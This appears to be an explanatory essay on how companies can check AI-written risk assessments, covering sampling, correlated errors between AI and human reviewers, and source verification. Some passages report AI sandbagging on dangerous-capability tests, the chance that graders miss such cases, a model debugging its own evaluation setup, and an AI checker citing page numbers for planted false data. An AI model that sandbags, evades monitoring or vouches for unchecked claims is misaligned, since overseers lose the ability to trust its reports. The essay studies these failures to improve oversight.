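The estimate is rough, because three errors in a sample of 60 are consistent with anything from five to 41 errors among the 320. A sample here would have about a 3% chance of containing no errors, and even then the company couldn't rule out 14 errors among the 320. Repeating the test on each new risk assessment and pooling the results would narrow the range, as long as the tool and its settings stayed the same.

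Checking the sample also removes few errors. If the reviewer corrects all three errors in it, 19 remain in the document instead of 22. The company gains an estimate of its triage recall, which it can't get from the flagged claims however carefully she reads them. An error in the sample may help her find others. If she discovers that the retention period came from a superseded contract, she can search for every other claim that cites the same contract.

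The reviewer will miss some errors in the sample too, but this doesn't distort her estimate of triage recall if she misses the same proportion in the queue. Suppose she catches 75% of the errors in both. She finds 18 in the queue, and her sample leads her on average to estimate 12 among the unflagged claims. She underestimates the total, at 30 instead of 40, but her estimate of recall is 18/30, or 60%, which matches the true figure of 24/40.

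They no longer cancel if she is less careful with claims labelled "low risk". If the label halves her catch rate, she estimates from her sample that there are only six errors among the unflagged claims. Her estimate of triage recall rises to 18/24, or 75%, so the label makes the triage look better than it is. The company can avoid this by mixing the 60 sampled claims into the queue and hiding all the labels until she has finished. It should also draw the sample with a random number generator, since a tool that picks its own sample could leave out the same errors again.

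Metzger's translation study in effect contains a large elusion test. Metzger first ranked all 46,479 translations with a cruder risk score, based partly on how rare the Pali wording was and how much the AI translations differed from each other. The panel then judged samples from every part of the ranking.

| Group | Serious errors | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 highest-risk translations | 28.0% | 49.6% |
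| Sample of 500 from the lowest-risk fifth | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Estimate for all 46,479 | 2.9% | 12.2% |

Half of the 500 highest-risk translations contained an error, so someone who read only those would think the score worked very well. But the lowest-risk fifth had an error rate of 10%, almost as high as the average, which means about 930 of its 9,295 translations had something wrong with them. The true number is probably lower, because the panel tended to see minor errors where Metzger saw none. Even so, "low risk" translations were less likely to contain a serious error, but only slightly less likely to contain any error at all.

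### AI laboratories that triage their own evaluations

AI laboratories have a similar problem, because safety tests of a new model can produce more transcripts than their staff can read. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid triggering safeguards. According to *Section 4b*, which summarises part of Anthropic's system card (its report on the model's safety tests), a model graded 1,000 transcripts. Twenty went to manual review, and one of those showed possible sandbagging.

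These numbers measure how often a flag turned up a case, which was once in 20 for sandbagging, but not how many cases the grading model missed among the other 980 transcripts. A model that can sandbag convincingly may also produce transcripts that another model doesn't flag, much as the company's tool doesn't flag a claim that matches the original contract. An elusion test would help, but it would need a large sample. If staff read 100 of the 980 at random and found nothing, there could still be as many as 27 cases in the rest.

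Anthropic has also disclosed that it used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong essay on the model's *System Card* (2026). Debugging isn't triage, but a faulty repair that dropped or mislabelled some results would also hide problems from the evaluators. The disclosure isn't evidence that this happened. The essay describes Anthropic as more transparent than any other leading laboratory, so the lack of a similar disclosure from a competitor would be a poor reason to think that its staff read everything themselves.

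## Does a second reviewer, human or AI, catch what the first one missed?

Hospitals often have two radiologists read the same mammogram. A company can likewise ask another employee, or another AI model, to check a risk assessment. The second check helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of correlated misses

Suppose two checkers each read all 400 claims in the invented company's risk assessment, and each misses 30% of the 40 wrong ones. One checker alone would leave 12 errors. If the checkers' misses are independent, both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the wrong claims, which is three or four errors. Cymek (2024) does the same calculation for component inspectors in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Detection rises from 70% with one inspector to 91% with two and 97.3% with three, but Cymek warns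 that inspectors who know about each other are rarely independent.

Let c be the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Then:

share of errors that both miss = 0.09 + 0.21c

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and the correlation between their misses is c, the share of errors they both miss is 0.09 + 0.21c. The 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the chance of a miss times the chance of a catch. At c = 0.5, both checkers miss 19.5% of the errors, more than twice the 9% they would both miss if they were independent.

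| Correlation (c) | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | Errors left, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% | 7.8 |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 12 |

A second checker who catches 70% of errors overall may catch only 35% of those the first one missed, because similar people or models tend to miss the same errors.

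Reviewers tend to miss the same errors for several reasons. Some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Two AI models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Reviewers may also work from the same incomplete material, for example if both receive the original contract without the amendment. A reviewer who sees the other's verdict may also adopt it, as Brown's AI judges often did with the false expert notes.

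### Different AI models, same wrong answers

A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes, even if it comes from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

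Models from the same company agreed on their errors slightly more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers, so better models may be less likely to catch each other's errors. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

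The 60% measures how often two models fail in the same way when both fail, so it is not an estimate of c, which measures how often they fail on the same items. Both matter to a reviewer, because when both models are wrong, their answers alert her to the problem only if they differ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does estimate the correlation. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which in the example above would leave about seven errors out of 40. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

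independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges would never raise that number above 2.6. Choosing models from different developers made little difference, since the correlation was 0.44 within a developer's models and 0.39 across developers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

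The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people read in different ways. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of human readers agreed.

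Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions, where a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%.

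This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because a company without ground truth can't tell which judge is best. Kohli's average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random. The dissenting votes can also be useful. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was sometimes outvoted. In Kohli's data, about 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts were on pairs where at least one judge disagreed. A person who checked only those pairs would find most of the errors but would have to read 68% of the material.

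### AI judges that favour related models

Correlated errors also distort the scores AI judges give. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer and used its answers as the key for grading all the others. These judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

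Earlier studies had found that AI judges prefer their own writing (self-preference). Kim's test used only multiple-choice answers, so the judges had no text to recognise, and shared errors were enough to produce favouritism. If the invented company hears from a vendor that a second model graded the vendor's tool at 95%, it should therefore ask who made the second model and whether anybody has compared that model's grades with answers that people checked.

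### AI checkers and altered evidence

Checking a document against its sources is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to document checking in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. A researcher had extracted information from ten documents for a literature review, and the team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the result against the documents. When the team then put 39 deliberate errors into the extracted data and asked again, the model detected two of them.

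The second reviewer confirmed nine of the ten wrong publication dates. When the team swapped whole columns and rows, so that entries were under the wrong heading or beside the wrong document, it reported that the entries were correct and cited page numbers for them. It also gave page numbers for two random sentences the team had inserted. Readers usually take a page number as a sign that someone opened the source, so this second check would have made the wrong data look more reliable.

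The model dates from 2024 and had to check five documents at a time, which probably made the task harder. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) also used older models, but with a more careful set of errors. Two open models reviewed research papers containing 145 planted errors, each contradicting something else in the same paper. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

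Newer models can fail in the same way. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) examines AI agents that change computer network settings. Before the system declares a change complete, it collects evidence from the affected devices, and an AI verifier decides whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound evidence files. One version contained an outdated snapshot, for example, and another presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device.

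Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every file three times. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones, so the second AI verifier caught nothing the first had missed, and their agreement would have reassured anyone who saw it. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 altered ones. The checker had an easier task because the researchers had written its rules for these four defects, and it would not recognise other kinds. But it succeeded where both models failed because it worked differently. An outdated snapshot is much the same problem as a superseded contract, and a rule can compare dates without judging whether the text is plausible.

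### Is a different model better than a second look?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same AI model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. AI models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten set-ups. In the main comparison, Claude did the first review in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it had written the material. The second review came from either another fresh Claude session or OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

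| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

Claude's first review found 56 errors. A second review by Claude found eight more, while one by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer, since it found as many errors on its own as the two Claude reviews did together. Comparing two GPT-5.4 reviews with a mixed pair, one from each model, would separate that explanation from any benefit of using a different model. On the 29 items for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gain came from having a different model or a more capable one.

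Song also discloses problems with the records. The files for the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song excluded one run in another same-model set-up because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the program that had created the files. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best of them. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program decided which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords. Many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found.

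The mixed pair was also far from independent. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors and missed 65 of the same errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Together they found 85 errors, while independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught only two more. When Song repeated the comparison on an older public collection of AI errors, the mixed pair's advantage was half a percentage point, indistinguishable from zero.

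Some of Song's less certain results are relevant to governance documents. On the tutorials, every set-up with a different model did better than any with Claude, but on code, a fresh Claude session did better than any of the other models. A risk assessment is more like a tutorial than like code, so it may benefit more from review by a different model. But a weak second model is a poor choice, because the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors on average than another fresh Claude session.

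Claude did significantly worse when asked to check again in the same conversation after its first review than when it started a new one. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which AI models worked in sequence as worker, verifier and director. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

### Two people and one tool

Human checkers share the tool, the documents and the knowledge that someone else is also responsible, even though they don't share training data. Skitka repeated the flight simulation with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and worked on multiplication problems. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

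On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). A second person made no detectable difference to either figure. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, fewer than 10% of the events would have been missed by both. The multiplication problems may explain some of this difference, but a second reviewer in a company usually has other work as well.

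Another explanation is that people put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team score cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even with their results combined, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

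Two reviewers can catch no more errors than one if each catches fewer with a partner and their misses are modestly correlated. Suppose a person catches 70% of errors alone but 25% fewer, or 52.5%, with a partner. Two such people would together catch 77% if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, they would catch 70%, the same as one person working alone.

When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. A shared status line such as "reviewed by compliance and legal" is more like the team score, because neither reviewer expects anyone to find out which of them missed an error.

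People also adjust their effort to how reliable they think the first reviewer is. Cymek describes an experiment in which participants checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. When the first reviewer was very reliable, participants spent less time checking and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

The reduced effort may not show up in a log of the reviewer's activity. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects by moving a small window of sharp focus over each one. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who followed the robot found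 3.3. Both groups spent the same time, uncovered the same area and said they had tried hard. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A compliance system that records how long a reviewer kept each source open would not detect this.

### When a second check is worth having

The circuit boards also show how valuable a second check can be. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. The students who followed it checked less well than they would have without it, but they still found about three of the five defects it missed, leaving fewer than two undetected. Students who worked alone missed about a fifth of all the defects, or 19. However, the robot's marks were invented for the experiment, and a real tool might miss the same defects that people find hard to see.

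Checkers do better when they work separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. In Cymek's experiments, which used images like mammograms, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time than their partners, while those who couldn't see them showed no sign of loafing. Teams in both arrangements still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can help even when it isn't blind.

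The company also has to decide what to do when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each catches 70% of the 40 wrong claims, with a correlation of 0.5, and objects to 10% of the 360 correct ones. If one objection reopens a claim, the pair catches about 32 errors, compared with 28 for one reviewer alone. But the number of false objections could rise from 36 to 68, and somebody has to investigate them all. If the company acts only when both reviewers object, the pair catches about 24 errors, fewer than one reviewer alone.

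A second reviewer could often find more errors by reading claims the tool did not flag than by rereading the flagged ones. In the company's current arrangement, the first reviewer receives 80 flagged claims and misses six of the 24 errors in them. A colleague with the same 75% catch rate who rereads those claims would find 4.5 of the six on average if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but 2.25 if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. The colleague could instead read 80 of the 320 unflagged claims, chosen at random and with the labels hidden. Those would contain four errors on average, and the colleague would find three. Rereading the flagged claims is better only if the correlation is below one-third. The correlation was 0.31 for Song's mixed pair and 0.39 for Kohli's judges. It could easily be above one-third for two colleagues with the same training who work from the same folder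 of documents.

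## How much can be checked against source data?

Comparing a claim with its source takes time, and people can make mistakes even with the right source in front of them. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have measured both.

### Three ways to check an answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the US public online to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To create these, the researchers asked an LLM for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited them to match the format and detail of the correct ones. For example,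 the wrong location for a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada.

Each participant had one of three kinds of support. One group could open and search the full article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as closest in wording to the answer. The third group saw only an explanation written by an LLM. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the LLM to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

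| | Full article | Retrieved passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The LLM explanation cut the time per judgment by 45%, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors people caught, because someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have been right 70% of the time.

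The published averages are enough to work that out. Let h be the share of correct answers that people accepted and f the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then:

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3f

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h and leaves 0.6f − 0.3, so:

f = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| Calculated from the averages | Full article | Retrieved passages | LLM explanation |
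|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with the LLM explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues don't report these percentages in their text, and the calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. But their own comparison of accuracy on the wrong answers shows the same pattern. People with LLM explanations did significantly worse than either of the other groups, and the gap was wider for the retrieved passages than for the full article.

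The participants did not notice the difference. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, and those who saw explanations trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the others did. Accuracy suffered most when answers listed or summarised several points. For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference.

These participants were not experts and had no stake in the data, so professional reviewers might do better. The articles were short, and participants never had to look for the right one. The researchers had the LLM argue for every answer, including the wrong ones. The result therefore shows how persuasive explanations affect readers, and an AI checker asked for an honest verdict might mislead them less. But a governance tool that displays its own rationale beside each claim does much the same as the LLM in the experiment.

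### From 15 answers to 400 claims

If the reviewer in the invented company checked all 400 claims at these speeds and error rates, the results would be as follows.

| | Full source | Retrieved passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 400 claims | 5 h 5 min | 3 h 40 min | 2 h 49 min |
| Wrong claims accepted, out of 40 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Correct claims rejected, out of 360 | 33 | 57 | 7 |

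With passages instead of explanations, she would spend 51 more minutes and let through 16 fewer errors. She would also raise 50 more false objections, which somebody would have to answer. All these times are rough, because Irons and colleagues timed only the judgments people got right.

Five hours is also an optimistic estimate for real governance documents. The reviewer has to find the vendor's contract, learn that an amendment exists and work out which clause applies. If that adds two minutes per claim, the full check takes more than 18 hours, for a document the tool may have written in half an hour. Tate and Yang describe this imbalance and report that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up with the volume.

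Court reviewers in Los Angeles have the source documents but too little time to check them fully. If someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment against them, but it must first check that the company suing has met the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. The case files average about 55 pages. Law students the researchers had trained to apply the same requirements took 14.1 minutes per case.

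The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. In 4%, they found defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. The reviewers had not been misled by an AI tool, but they had only a few minutes to compare the evidence with a list of legal requirements.

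### Can checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more its output needs to be checked by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He gives his reasons in a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). AI models don't understand whether facts are accurate, and users can't see how a tool reached its answer. Lawyers must stand by everything they submit, so they have to check all of it, and the more they trust AI, the more its mistakes can harm their clients.

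This is a hypothesis about time, but Yuvaraj does not measure time to test it. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, makes that point and adds that lawyers already verify memos by junior colleagues. It also argues that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from a blank page, even with verification. Another lawyer objected in the comments that confirming an invented case doesn't exist can take a long time, and that the reviewer also has to look for what the AI left out.

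The comparison with a junior colleague's memo is weaker than it looks, because a junior lawyer who cites a case has usually opened it, while an AI draft may arrive with nothing checked. The tool can still save time. Suppose an employee of the invented company would need 40 hours to research and write the risk assessment by hand, and the tool needs half an hour. The tool saves time as long as checking takes less than about six minutes per claim. At 45.8 seconds per claim it saves more than 34 hours, and at ten minutes the work takes 27 hours longer than it would by hand.

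Measurements from two legal projects gave opposite results. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court and had 66 law students review cases, half of them with the assistant's recommendations. Average accuracy per requirement was about 88% without the recommendations and 94% with them, and the average time fell from about 49 seconds to 37. The published rates imply that unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects and aided students 75, counting a case more than once if several students reviewed it.

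In *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, checking AI search results was no faster than answering questions from scratch, though the researchers had expected it to be. Law students and a paralegal took two to three hours to answer eight questions about Canadian case law, or about 15 to 23 minutes per question. Experts then took over an hour per question to judge whether the court decisions that AI search systems had found for similar questions were relevant. They were checking results from three systems, so each system took a little over 20 minutes, about as long as answering a question. This was not a controlled experiment, and judging relevance is a different task from checking a finished answer.

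The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. The Los Angeles students checked seven fixed requirements in one file, and the assistant pointed them to the relevant quotation or table. Confirming that a complaint gives the date of the last payment is much faster than searching 55 pages for it. The Canadian experts had to read and understand a court decision to judge whether it bore on a tenant's problem, and a tool that found the decision did not spare them that work. A risk assessment contains claims of both kinds, so the same tool may save time in checking the retention period but not in checking the legal analysis.

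Yuvaraj's argument also assumes that people do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models what happens when the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, and concludes that economic pressure leads organisations to use unverified work rather than slow down. A company that skips the check keeps the time it saved through automation until someone finds an error.

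*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, lists five options for a lawyer when verification takes a lot of work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. A company that chooses the last option should at least find out how large the risk is.

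### Checking a random sample

A reviewer can estimate the error rate of a whole document from a random sample, just as she can for the claims that a tool left unflagged. Suppose the company has bought a better tool, and only eight of the 400 claims (2%) are wrong. The reviewer draws 50 claims at random and checks them thoroughly. The chance that the first wrong claim is outside her sample is 350/400. If it is, the chance that the second is also outside is 349/399, and so on for all eight:

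350/400 × 349/399 × … × 343/393 = 0.34

So even if she recognises every wrong claim she draws, about a third of the time she will find nothing wrong in a document that contains eight errors. If she recognises only 74% of them, as people with the full article did in the CSIRO experiment, the chance of finding nothing rises to 46%.

A sample without errors still puts an upper limit on the document's likely error rate. According to the rule of three, if n randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that all n sampled claims are correct is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. For a clean sample of 50, the limit is 3/50, or 6%, which would be 24 wrong claims out of 400.

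The rule is a little too pessimistic when the sample is a large part of the document, so the last column below gives exact limits.

| Claims sampled | Time at 45.8 seconds each | Chance of missing all eight errors | Errors possible after a clean sample (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 min | 34% | up to 21 |
| 100 | 76 min | 10% | up to 10 |
| 200 | 2 h 33 min | 0.4% | up to 4 |

If the reviewer finds an error, correcting it is not enough, because one wrong claim in a sample of 50 suggests there are about eight in the whole document.

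Sampling also gives all errors equal weight, so a misspelled street name counts as much as a false statement that a recruiter looks at every rejection. A random sample measures only how often errors happen, while Williams notes that risk analysts also consider how severe a failure is and how likely somebody is to catch it before it does harm.

Suppose one of the eight errors is the retention period, and keeping applicants' data for 180 days would break the law. A sample of 50 has a one-in-eight chance of including that claim. To have a 95% chance of including it, the reviewer would need to sample 380 of the 400 claims.

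She should therefore check every claim that could do serious harm if it were false, and sample the rest. Checking 30 such claims takes 23 minutes at the CSIRO speed, or five hours at ten minutes each. Someone who knows the business should choose which claims to check by asking what would happen if each were wrong. The tool's confidence in a claim doesn't indicate how much harm an error would do.

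### What code can check

A simple program can check some claims, such as dates, contract numbers and quotations, against the source. Each one either matches or doesn't, and the program can check thousands as reliably as one.

The Los Angeles assistant works partly in this way. An LLM first picks out quotations and tables from the case file that are relevant to a requirement. Ordinary code then searches for each one in the original documents, allowing for small differences such as spacing, and replaces it with the exact text from the file. The assistant discards anything the code can't find before the LLM writes its recommendation. This makes it hard for the LLM to cite a quotation that doesn't exist, though it can still misread a real one. A check like this might have caught the invented quotations in Deloitte's report and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion.

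*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. The system uses fixed rules to compare dates, numbers and identifiers with the input, so it accepts 03.11.2024 as a match for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that differs by one character. Free text cannot be compared exactly, so the system calculates how similar in meaning each statement is to the source. It detected over 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 72% of invented free-text statements, and reports took 30% less time to write.

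Even the fixed rules evidently missed some errors. A program can check dates and identifiers only if it recognises them in the text and has a source to compare them with. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. It found that public legal databases often lack official page numbers, without which a program cannot confirm that a quotation is on the page cited.

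The best model in the paper scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that is high only if a checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. All of the systems had the most trouble detecting when the brief misrepresented a real source, which is also the kind of error most likely to affect the outcome of a case. A program can match "90 days" to the vendor's original contract, but it can find the amendment only if somebody has told it to look for later versions.

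Many rules mix the two kinds of check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A few lines of code can check the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If the firm leaves that judgment to code too, the program may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

LLMs may not reliably sort claims into those that code can check and those that need judgment. Rhodes asked four models to do this for 832 conditions, most of them taken from laws, guidance and instructions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. But of 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable by code and Llama classified 145. Of 73 conditions from the rules for a working AI agent, GPT-4o classified more as checkable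 than Llama did, 62 against 48. When all four models agreed that code could check one of the agent's conditions, they were wrong 17% of the time.

Rhodes works for a company in this field, and an LLM supplied most of the labels that he treats as correct, so the 17% is uncertain. But the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on those labels, and it suggests that people should decide which claims to leave to code. The invented company can manage this by sorting the fields of its risk-assessment template once and reusing the result. Rhodes, though, is concerned with agents that constantly encounter rules nobody has sorted in advance.

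If code could settle 150 of the 400 claims, the reviewer would need a little over three hours to check the other 250 at the CSIRO speed. She would then have more time for the claims that require her to understand a contract.

### Claims that no source settles

All of these methods check a claim against a record that can confirm or refute it. Some of the most important errors in a governance output can't be caught this way.

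Williams argues that nothing in an output points to what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. He cites a New York judge who saw AI-written filings ignore binding appeal court decisions. For similar reasons, he says that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents. He is right about omissions, since nobody has a list of everything the document should have mentioned, but the claims a document contains can be sampled, because 400 claims are a fixed list.

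A reviewer can sometimes avoid redoing all the work by starting from the source instead of the document. For example, she might draw 20 complaints at random from the recruiter's inbox, provided she knows it exists, and find that the risk assessment reflects none of them. Checking the assessment's 400 claims would not reveal that omission.

A synthesis combines several facts into a conclusion, such as "the vendor's safeguards are adequate overall", which can be wrong even when every fact is correct. Automated checks can also flag legitimate syntheses as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 claims by a Gemini model that an automated check had marked as unsupported by the documents. About 60% were reasonable combinations of several passages, worded too differently from the originals for the check to match them. The other 40% were inventions or misreadings. A company that deleted every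 claim marked as unsupported would lose much of the useful analysis along with the errors.

Checking a conclusion like this requires examining the reasoning behind it. *Don't Trust. Verify* (Rochia, 2026), an opinion article by a former compliance officer who now runs a company, distinguishes review from verification. For Rochia, a reviewer judges whether an output is acceptable, while a verifier examines the inputs, assumptions and alternatives behind it. He describes a company that approves a regulatory summary and uses it for a decision. When somebody challenges the decision weeks later, the company can't reconstruct how the tool arrived at its interpretation. Asking the tool to explain itself may not help, because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, an LLM's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

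Source data can't confirm a forecast when it is made, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the risk assessment puts the chance of a discrimination lawsuit next year at 5%, the reviewer can check the data behind the estimate but not the estimate itself. Even at the end of the year, the outcome wouldn't prove the estimate right or wrong. The company could record such forecasts and check whether about 5% of the events it rated at 5% happen, but that would take years.

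Finally, the source itself may be wrong. Worledge and colleagues could not test their assistant against the Los Angeles court's past decisions, because the court had made them under severe time pressure. Using those decisions would have penalised the assistant for flagging real defects. Instead, they had at least three law students assess each case afresh and used the majority view. Even the students' answers only establish whether the documents in the file meet the legal requirements. If a company's sworn statement about a debt is false but consistent with the rest of the file, neither the assistant nor the students would find out.

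The invented company's hiring logs have the same weakness. A program can count how many rejected applications have a recruiter's name in the "reviewed by" field, but it can't determine whether the recruiter read the applications or clicked through 50 in a minute.

### Safety assessments without ground truth

Companies that develop AI face an extreme version of this problem when they assess whether a new model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents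 tried to deceive anyone.

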